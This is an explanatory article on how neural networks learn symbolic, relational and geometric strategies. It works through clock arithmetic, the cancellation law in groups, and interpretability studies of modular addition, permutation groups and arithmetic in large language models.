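# Symbolic and relational strategies in neural networks: pattern matching and the cancellation law as learned algorithms

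## What it means to solve a problem by symbols, relations or geometry

Symbolic and relational strategies are ways for a neural network to solve a problem by comparing the symbols in its input with one another and applying rules to the matches. They are usually contrasted with geometric strategies, in which the network places its symbols in a space where distances and angles encode the answer. A network learns either kind through training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its computation, until its answers come out right. Two networks can reach the same right answers by different strategies, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out which strategy a network uses. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. The strategy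 determines where the network will fail. For example, a network that relies on fixed positions for its symbols goes wrong when the symbols change their meaning, and one that copies from earlier statements goes wrong when there is nothing suitable to copy.

### One sum, two methods

Addition on a clock face can be solved by geometry. Five hours after nine o'clock, the hour hand points at two, so 9 + 5 = 2 on the clock. Anyone who knows the positions of the numerals can find this by adding angles. Nine is 270 degrees clockwise from the top, and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees. The total of 420 degrees is one full circle plus 60 degrees, which is the position of the two. The method needs no worked examples, but the numeral 9 must always stand for 270 degrees.

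Now suppose someone replaces the numerals with letters without revealing which letter stands for which hour. We see a list of correct sums and have to complete "kd=". If the list includes "kd=p", we can copy its answer, p. If it contains only "dk=p", we can still copy p, because clock addition gives the same result in either order. Neither method uses angles or requires knowing which hours k, d and p stand for. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, gave small neural networks problems of this kind, with new meanings for the letters in every sequence. A completed statement such as "kd=p" is a *fact*, the unfinished one at the end of the sequence is the *query*, and answering "kd=" from "dk=p" is *commutative copying*.

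Adding angles is a *geometric strategy*. The network represents each symbol by a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point or an arrow in space. The vector's position encodes what the symbol means, and the network computes the answer from angles, distances or projections. Looking up the sum is a *relational strategy*. It depends only on how the symbols relate to each other (same, different, occurring together), so if the symbols are renamed consistently, the answer is renamed in the same way. A *symbolic strategy* is a relational strategy that can be written as explicit rules over variables, such as "find the fact with the same left side and copy its answer".

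There is no sharp line between relational and symbolic strategies. A network might score every letter by how often it has appeared near k and near d, weight recent appearances more heavily, and answer with the highest-scoring letter. This procedure would still work if the letters were renamed, yet few people would call it a rule. But any computation can in principle be written as rules, so the label "symbolic" is justified when the rules are few and short and still predict the network's answers, including its mistakes.

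### The renaming test

The phrase "renaming the symbols renames the answer" has an exact form. Let s be the input sequence, f(s) the answer to it, and π a renaming, meaning a one-to-one replacement of letters by letters that leaves punctuation such as "=" alone. The solution is relational if

f(π(s)) = π(f(s)) for every renaming π.

The left side is the answer to the renamed problem, and the right side is the original answer, renamed. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the property with a task in which the network must return the symbol that followed the earlier occurrence of the last symbol. The answer is b for the sequence "ab…a" and v for the renamed sequence "uv…u", and one mechanism solves both.

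Suppose a clock has four positions, 0 to 3, and π swaps the names 1 and 2. A network that adds angles with fixed meanings answers "1+1=" with 2, so the test requires it to answer "2+2=" with 1, but it answers 0 and fails. A network that copies from the context passes, because it completes "1+1=" with 2 after seeing "1+1=2", and "2+2=" with 1 after seeing the renamed fact "2+2=1".

The words "for every renaming" carry weight, because some renamings are harmless even to the angle method. Swapping 1 and 3 turns the clock into its mirror image and leaves every sum true. Musat and colleagues capture this by attaching to each task a relation R, the set of symbol combinations that the solver must know beforehand, and admitting only those renamings that preserve it:

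Aut(V, R) = {π : w ∈ R if and only if π(w) ∈ R},

where V is the vocabulary and w is a combination of symbols. When R is the fixed addition table of the four-position clock, only the mirror swap and the renaming that changes nothing survive. When the task depends on no prior knowledge about particular symbols, every renaming is admissible, and the test has its full force.

A network outputs probabilities for all possible answers, so in practice the test should compare the probability of an answer t given s with the probability of π(t) given π(s). This also avoids a problem with ties, where a solver that picks the alphabetically first of two equally good answers would fail the strict version for a trivial reason. The test should also include new symbols, because a network can pass on every symbol in its training data and still fail on one whose vector training never adjusted. *When can transformers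 reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) tests this harder case. In its simplest task, the network must label a pair +1 if it fits the template αα, as AA and BB do, and −1 if it fits αβ, as AB does, and the test pairs contain only symbols absent from the training data. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) explains why many learning algorithms fail at this. Depending on the input encoding and the training procedure, an algorithm may be unable to distinguish two inputs that contain only unfamiliar symbols.

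Even in its strictest form, the renaming test describes a network's behaviour and cannot by itself show how the network computes its answers. A network could read the facts about the lettered clock, work out that k must be nine o'clock and d five, give each letter an angle for that one sequence, and add the angles. Its answers would change correctly with every renaming, although it computes them with trigonometry. A table that stored an answer for every possible sequence would also pass. The test can rule out a solution that relies on the letters having fixed meanings. To choose among the remaining solutions, researchers have to examine the network's internals and change something in them.

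### The parts of a transformer

Todd and colleagues studied transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In the lettered-clock problem, the tokens are single letters and punctuation marks. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer's computation in a form that keeps its parts separate.

The *token embedding* is a learned table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for a token k is the same wherever k occurs, so any fixed meaning that training gives k can be stored there. This vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position in the sequence. Every later layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds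 of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, enough for different components to write in different directions without interfering with one another.

An *attention head* is the component that moves information between positions. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. For each position j that is not later than i, the head computes a score, the dot product of W_Q xᵢ with W_K xⱼ, where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then writes

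W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

into the residual stream at position i, where W_V and W_O are two further learned matrices. W_Q and W_K thus determine where the head looks, and W_V and W_O determine what it writes when it looks there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. A head can select a position because of one property and carry away quite another: it could select the answer position of "kd=p" because k and d stood before it, and bring back p. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs independently.

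An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron, an older kind of neural network) follows the heads in each block. It processes the vector at each position separately and can combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of the small models they analyzed and acknowledged that they had made much less progress in understanding them.

The unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. *Promoting* a token means raising its logit, and *demoting* it means lowering its logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying a single head's output by the unembedding matrix shows roughly which tokens that head promotes or demotes, excluding its effects through later layers.

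### Groups and the cancellation law

Copying is of no use when the context lacks both "kd=p" and "dk=p". Other rules can still produce the answer, and they come from the structure of the arithmetic. The clock is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third. The smallest group that shows everything needed here is the cyclic group of order 4, written C₄, whose elements are the four positions of the small clock. Write e for no turn, a for a quarter turn, b for a half turn and c for three quarters. An entry in the table is the product of the element that labels its row and the element that labels its column:

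| | e | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | e | a | b | c |
| **a** | a | b | c | e |
| **b** | b | c | e | a |
| **c** | c | e | a | b |

The table shows three of the four defining properties of a group at a glance. Every entry is one of the four letters, which is *closure*. The row and column of e repeat the headings, so ex = xe = x for every x, and e is the *identity*. Every row contains e, so each element has an *inverse* that undoes it. A quarter turn and a three-quarter turn undo each other, and b undoes itself. The fourth property, *associativity*, (xy)z = x(yz), is harder to see in the table, but it holds for turns because only the total turn counts. C₄ is also *commutative*, meaning that xy = yx, so the table is symmetric about its diagonal. Not all groups are commutative, and commutative copying gives wrong answers in those that are not.

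The *cancellation law* follows from these properties in two lines. Write x⁻¹ for the inverse of x.

If xy = xz, then x⁻¹(xy) = x⁻¹(xz), so (x⁻¹x)y = (x⁻¹x)z, and therefore y = z.

If yx = zx, then (yx)x⁻¹ = (zx)x⁻¹, so y(xx⁻¹) = z(xx⁻¹), and therefore y = z.

The proof uses inverses, associativity and the identity. It never changes the order of a product, so the law also holds in non-commutative groups. If an element appeared twice in the row of x, two different elements y and z would satisfy xy = xz, which the law forbids. Each row therefore has n cells filled from n elements without repetition, so it contains every element exactly once. The same is true of columns. Mathematicians call such a table a *Latin square*, and Sudoku has the same rule for its rows and columns.

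A Latin square lets us find answers by elimination. Suppose the query is "ab=" and the context contains "ae=a", "aa=b" and "bb=e". The facts "ae=a" and "aa=b" have the same left symbol as the query, so a and b have already been used in its row. The fact "bb=e" has the same right symbol, so e has already been used in its column. Only c is left, which is the correct answer. This reasoning doesn't require knowing that a is a quarter turn, but it does require knowing that the only candidates are e, a, b and c. We know this from closure, which means that products of elements of the group stay in the group.

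Four related structures help to establish which property a solution depends on, and Todd and colleagues tested their network on examples of each.

- A *dihedral group* Dₙ consists of the n rotations and n reflections of a regular polygon with n sides; it is not commutative when n is 3 or more, but as a group it has cancellation.
- A *semigroup* has an associative operation and need have neither identity nor inverses, so cancellation can fail, as it does in multiplication on the numbers 0 to 3 with wraparound at 4, where 2·1 and 2·3 both equal 2.
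- A *quasigroup* is a set in which the equations ax = b and ya = b always have exactly one solution, which secures cancellation without associativity; the tables of finite quasigroups are exactly the Latin squares.
- A *magma* is any set with any operation that stays within it, and nothing guarantees cancellation there.

Subtraction on the four-position clock is a quasigroup but not a group. Its table is a Latin square, but the operation is not associative, since (0−0)−1 is 3 while 0−(0−1) is 1. A solver that has learned elimination should work on such a table whenever elimination leaves a single candidate, while one that depends on associativity should fail.

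### Whether networks can manipulate variables

Rules like these contain variables. The cancellation law, for example, holds for every x, y and z. Long before transformers, researchers disputed whether neural networks could work with variables at all. Allen Newell, in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), held that artificial intelligence's most fundamental contribution to the study of the mind was the idea of a physical system that has symbols and manipulates them. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the neural networks of the time were not such systems. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) recounts their main example, which was that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbolic models ensured this by construction, and networks did not. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable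 Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a way of storing symbols together with their roles. Adding the symbols' vectors alone loses their order. If a is (1, 2) and b is (3, 1), the sum for both "ab" and "ba" is (4, 3). Smolensky's scheme gives each role a vector too, multiplies every component of a symbol's vector by every component of its role's vector (the tensor product), and adds up the results. With (1, 0) for the left place and (0, 1) for the right, "ab" becomes a grid with the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and "ba" becomes the same grid with the columns swapped. As long as the role vectors are linearly independent, one can recover exactly which symbol fills which role.

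Gary Marcus based the objection on how networks learn. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus 2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), describes a small network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. People who see such examples expect 1111 to yield 1111, but the network generally returned 1110. In training, the change to a connection is proportional to the activity of the input unit it comes from, so the connections from a unit that is always 0 never change, and each output unit learns independently of the others. Some settings of the weights do copy every input correctly, so Marcus's objection was that the standard training method fails to find them from restricted examples, not that networks cannot represent rules. The argument concerned networks older and simpler than transformers. In a task that gives letters new meanings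 in every sequence, training covers every letter in every kind of role, so good performance is compatible with Marcus's result. Generalizing freely to symbols the network has never seen is a separate and harder test.

### Rules carried out by vectors

The dispute has since moved from whether networks can handle symbolic structure to how they do it. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compiled symbolic programs into a modified transformer that executes them exactly. This proves that such a network can follow rules over meaningless symbols, but leaves open whether training produces anything similar, since the weights came from a compiler. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks trained on data, including seven large language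 models. They replaced the networks' internal vectors with tensor products of symbols and roles fitted to approximate them, and behaviour changed little or not at all. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. These results are strong evidence about how networks store symbolic structure, but, as Marcus had already pointed out about tensor products, applying rules to symbols takes further machinery beyond binding them to roles.

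Everything in a transformer is a vector, so finding vectors, even in a neat geometric arrangement, does not show which kind of strategy is at work. For example, Musat and colleagues describe one elementary operation of an attention head as comparing token embeddings directly with each other. If the embeddings all have length one and are at right angles to each other, the dot product is 1 when two symbols are the same and 0 when they differ. This operation is geometric in that it measures an angle, but it uses the embeddings only to tell which symbol is which, so randomly reassigning them among the letters would leave every comparison unchanged. Shuffling the numerals on the clock face would make the sums wrong, because the position of each numeral encodes its value.

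A network can also combine these strategies more closely, by using a geometric operation to apply a symbolic rule. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB, with arbitrary tokens in the roles of A and B. Some heads in the trained networks represented a token's role regardless of its identity. Later layers then applied the rule by what looks like a rotation of the residual stream, which brought the right token into the directions that determine the output. Marcus (2003), in *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the same book, had dismissed whether networks use symbols "per se" as a question of definitions, and asked instead what representations are available and what the system does with them. For a trained transformer, this means finding out what the vectors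 encode and which operation uses them.

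## How networks do arithmetic when every token has a fixed meaning

If the token "5" means five in every problem, a network can store information about five in that token's embedding. The best-studied task of this kind is *modular addition*, in which the answer to a + b is the remainder when the sum is divided by p, so 3 + 5 = 1 when p = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs for p = 113. The network soon memorized these pairs, but its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then examined the network's internal workings to see what it had learned.

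### Adding angles with sines and cosines

The network adds angles on several clock faces at once. Each face has a frequency k, a whole number that sets the spacing of the numbers. On the face with frequency 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 follow one another around the circle. On the face with frequency 2, each number is two places past the one before it, so counting from 0 to p − 1 goes around twice. The angle between successive numbers is w = 2πk/p. The computation has four steps.

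1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the two numbers on the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these values and combine the products into the coordinates of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The weights already contain cos(wc) and sin(wc), so this step needs only a weighted sum.
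4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, which gives c the score Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The cosine of zero is 1, its largest value, so every frequency gives its highest score to the correct answer. Take 3 + 5 with p = 7 and k = 1. The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 turns them into (0.62, 0.78), which is exactly where 1 stands on the circle. The scores of the seven candidates are:

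| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads the runners-up by only 0.38. With both frequencies the lead grows to 1.60, because the correct answer has different neighbours on each circle. The neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2 on one circle, and 4 and 5 on the other. Adding k = 3, the last distinct frequency for p = 7, gives the correct answer a score of 3 and every other candidate a score of −0.5.

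A network does not need every frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five of the 56 available. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that when frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead with high probability grows no faster than in proportion to the logarithm of p. They also counted the frequencies in networks trained with many values of p, and the counts grew about as fast as the logarithm of p.

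Nanda and colleagues supported their interpretation with several kinds of evidence. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 fitted a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. This last result suggests that no second method was contributing to the answers, because removing one should have increased the loss.

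The same trigonometry appears in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image-generating model that receives the numbers as pictures.

### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 requires multiplication, which is awkward for a network built mainly from sums. An attention head can multiply because it scales the vector it copies by a weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this ability by training two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition with p = 59. The kind with ordinary attention learned the method above, which they call the *clock*. The kind with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input, learned a different method.

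Its embeddings also formed circles, but it averaged the vectors of a and b to get the midpoint between them. In the earlier example of 3 + 5 with p = 7, the midpoint lies at (−0.56, −0.27), inside the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 1, which have the same sum modulo 7, lies on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line through it. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza, which gave the method its name.

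In formulas, the midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point at angle w(a+b)/2. The network must double this angle and must ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values can do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for an MLP layer whose neurons apply *ReLU*, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for c is

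|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. For p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums equal 1 modulo 7. On a twelve-hour clock face, the factor can be zero. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so this circle alone cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several circles compensates for this. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of the problems correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

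The two methods therefore make different predictions, even for networks that always give the right answer. When a single circle was isolated, the pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A second test measured how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings. A network that uses only the average should respond identically whether the same change is made to a's vector or b's. The responses had a similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

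Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with little learned attention used the pizza algorithm and those with a lot used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more learned attention to use the clock algorithm. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers.

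### Different algorithms or different descriptions

Whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. If each number is a point on a circle, a pair of numbers is a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and addition maps each point on the torus to a point on a single circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that the clock and the pizza both compute this map and differ only in their intermediate stages.

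McCracken and colleagues find the common element in individual neurons. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose p = 6 and the answer is odd and divisible by 3. The odd candidates are 1, 3 and 5, and those divisible by 3 are 0 and 3, so the answer must be 3. Sets of equally spaced numbers like these are called *cosets*. A prime number such as 7 has no useful cosets of this kind, but the table above shows something similar. The frequency k = 1 favours the set {0, 1, 2} and k = 2 favours {1, 4, 5}, and the two sets share only the answer, 1. They call these sets *approximate cosets*. They proved that any neuron computing a wave of a single frequency is active only on such a set, and found that this description fitted neurons in clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs with up to four layers. This need not contradict the many non-circular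 embeddings that Zhong and colleagues saw, because an embedding can mix frequencies that later neurons separate.

On this account, trigonometry and the narrowing down of candidates describe the same computation, because the network uses waves to implement the sets of candidates. Both descriptions predict correct answers, but only the more detailed trigonometric one predicts that a network using the pizza algorithm will be less confident about 2 + 6 than about 0 + 1.

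Modular multiplication shows that the description of a network's method can also depend heavily on how the researcher analyzes it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies about equally, which made their method look unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which the earlier analysis had arranged the numbers. For multiplication modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If these numbers are placed in this order around a clock with positions 0 to 5, they can be multiplied by adding their positions. For example, 2 and 6 are at positions 2 and 3, which add to 5. The number at position 5 is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered this way,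 the network's embeddings contain only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clean groups, which shows that the network multiplies by adding angles.

### Matrices or cosets

Angles work for clock arithmetic because the order of turns doesn't matter. Among other groups, researchers have mostly studied S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, in which a product means carrying out one rearrangement after another. Order matters in S₅, so ab and ba usually differ. The network receives two of the 120 elements as tokens and must output their product. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. The remaining pairs are new combinations of the same elements, so the network can learn a fixed meaning for every token during training.

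Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), which means that multiplying the matrices reproduces the group's operation. *Irreducible* representations are those that cannot be split into smaller ones. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For a clock, ρ(g) is the 2-by-2 matrix that rotates the plane by g's angle, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the score from the Fourier solution, so modular addition is a special case.

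Their main evidence came from one network with a single hidden layer, trained on S₅. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits: the *sign* representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional *standard* representation. Chughtai and colleagues also extracted the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer almost without error. Removing the directions that carried the standard matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. They found the same features in networks trained on seven groups, although networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different representations.

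The explanation was weakest on the multiplication step. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, terms from ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that information about the product was present and that the network's output depended on it, but not how ReLU neurons multiply 4-by-4 matrices.

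Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. A coset is the set we get by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. In S₅, for instance, the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset.

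Suppose a neuron tests whether the product moves object 1 to place 5. The rearrangement that acts first moves object 1 to some place m, and the one that acts second moves whatever is at some place n to place 5. The product therefore moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when m = n. The neuron can check this by adding two inputs. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on m, and the second contributes the number for n with the opposite sign. The sum is zero only when m = n. ReLU discards negative sums, so a partner neuron with reversed signs detects those cases. If either neuron is active, object 1 does not end up at place 5, and the network raises the logits of all rearrangements that put it elsewhere. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of object and place, identify the product completely.

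This method looks much more like reasoning by rules than matrix multiplication does. It even works by elimination, but it doesn't use the cancellation law, which rules out answers that other facts in the context have already used. The network must have learned in advance where each of the 120 tokens sends each object. If we renamed the tokens, every test it uses would go wrong, so the method would fail as badly as the clock does.

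Stander and colleagues supported their reading with 128 networks trained on S₅. When they removed all neurons whose values did not concentrate on cosets, 126 of the networks lost no accuracy. They also changed the networks to test their account's predictions. Reversing the sign of one of a neuron's two inputs should destroy the match between m and n, and accuracy fell to zero. As predicted, reversing both did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since neurons would no longer discard negative sums, and the loss fell. They proved that the earlier evidence, logits that correlate with traces, would also appear in a network that only counts shared cosets.

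### A description that covers both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two accounts each described part of the same structure. The structure is easier to see in a smaller group, the six rearrangements of three objects. Each rearrangement g can act on an equilateral triangle as a rotation or reflection, given by a 2-by-2 matrix ρ(g). Let **b** be the arrow from the centre to one corner, and let **u** be any fixed direction. The number **u** · ρ(g)**b** is how far the corner lies in the direction **u** after the rearrangement. It is a combination of the entries of ρ(g), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed of neurons. It also depends only on which corner **b** lands on, so it takes at most three values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. For S₅ and its standard representation,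 the triangle's three arrows are replaced by five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions.

Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form exactly when both of the earlier observations hold. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of arrows, which is 25 for the standard representation. This explains why networks learn the second four-dimensional representation of S₅ much less often, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Its smallest set of arrows has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons.

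To compare the coset explanation with their own, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. The program used the explanation to build an idealized network, calculated the margin by which that network's correct answers beat the alternatives, and bounded how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than the possible error. If an explanation captures the network's structure, the program can prove high accuracy faster than by trying every input. For 100 networks trained on S₅, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time that trying every input would take. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these deviate from the circuit it describes. The coset explanation gave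 no useful guarantee for any network, but this doesn't refute it, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of it may have been too pessimistic.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that cannot be using the coset method as described, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could therefore have ruled out a wrong account, but passing them is only weak evidence that an account is correct.

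An algorithm's name usually fits some components of a network better than others. "Matrix multiplication" described the information available from the hidden layer, and "coset membership" described the inputs to single neurons. Neither name described how the neurons combine, and the disagreement there was about a mechanism that nobody had yet written down in full. A name is safer when it comes with a formula that predicts something the name was not chosen to fit, such as the count of 25 versus 100 neurons.

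### What theory can prove

These studies examined networks after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training leads to such solutions for any finite group. The network has two layers, separate embeddings for the left and right elements, and neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. It trains on the entire multiplication table in two stages. In the first, the directions of each neuron's weights change while their lengths stay fixed, and in the second, only the strength of each neuron's output changes. The outputs start so small that the network gives almost equal probability to every answer. The loss is then nearly linear in the logits, and each neuron learns almost independently of the others.

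According to the theorem, every neuron that starts from random weights ends up, with probability one, using a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, a mirror version that always accompanies it when weights are real-valued). When that representation consists of matrices, the neuron's coefficients become matrices of *rank one*, the simplest possible kind. The neuron's input then has the form **u** · ρ(g)b, which Wu and colleagues had found by inspection. Cosets also require b to be one of a few arrows that the group permutes, which rank one alone does not guarantee. The theorem therefore explains the appearance of representations more fully than that of cosets.

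For commutative groups He and colleagues could say more. The representation that is strongest in a neuron at the start almost always wins, and its rivals die out exponentially fast. Across many neurons, all representations appear equally often, and their combined logit for a candidate j is proportional, up to a constant, to

2·[j = ab] + [j = aa] + [j = bb],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock, the correct answer 1 gets a score of 2, while 6 (which is 3 + 3) and 3 (which is 5 + 5) get false peaks of 1. The correct answer still wins, and the second stage of training widens its lead.

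These assumptions limit how far the results apply to the experiments. The network trains on the entire table, which leaves no unseen pairs for testing generalization, the behavior that made grokking interesting. The theorem on single representations applies in the limit of infinitely long training on the simplified, nearly linear loss, but the bound relating this loss to the real one holds only for a finite time and loosens as training continues. The network also has no attention, so the proof does not cover transformers.

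*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) constructs perfect solutions algebraically for commutative groups, using a similar network with squaring neurons. It combines small networks that each satisfy some of the requirements into solutions with four or six neurons per frequency. About 95% of the solutions found by ordinary training had exactly this structure. Memorizing the whole table is also a perfect solution in this framework, but it takes as many neurons as the table has entries, and training that penalizes large weights favours the smaller solutions.

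### Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their sums do not wrap around. They still develop periodic features, as Tian notes in reviewing earlier work. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models were correct in roughly 77% to 98% of cases. They found that nine coordinates describe much of how the models represent a number. One is the number's size, and the others are its sine and cosine on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Combining a circle with a steadily growing coordinate makes a helix. For 27 + 38, the circle with period 10 can supply the last digit of 65, while the size and the circle with period 100 locate the answer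 more roughly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models run the clock algorithm on this helix. Attention heads bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers turn them into the helix of the sum, and later layers read off the answer. To test this, they replaced activations inside the models with fitted helices (a form of activation patching), which preserved much of the original effect. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices by multiplying sines and cosines, so the evidence for a clock is weaker than in Nanda and colleagues' small transformer.

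Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion from partly the same models. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B on all four basic operations. They located the components that matter for arithmetic, then examined what activates individual MLP neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5% of the total in Llama 3 8B, were enough for most of the model's performance. Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. For example, a neuron might respond when one operand lies in a certain range, or when the result has a certain remainder, and then promote all answers that fit. Many neurons together promote the correct answer, and none determines it alone. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem hurt performance on that problem more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.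 Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorization and a general algorithm.

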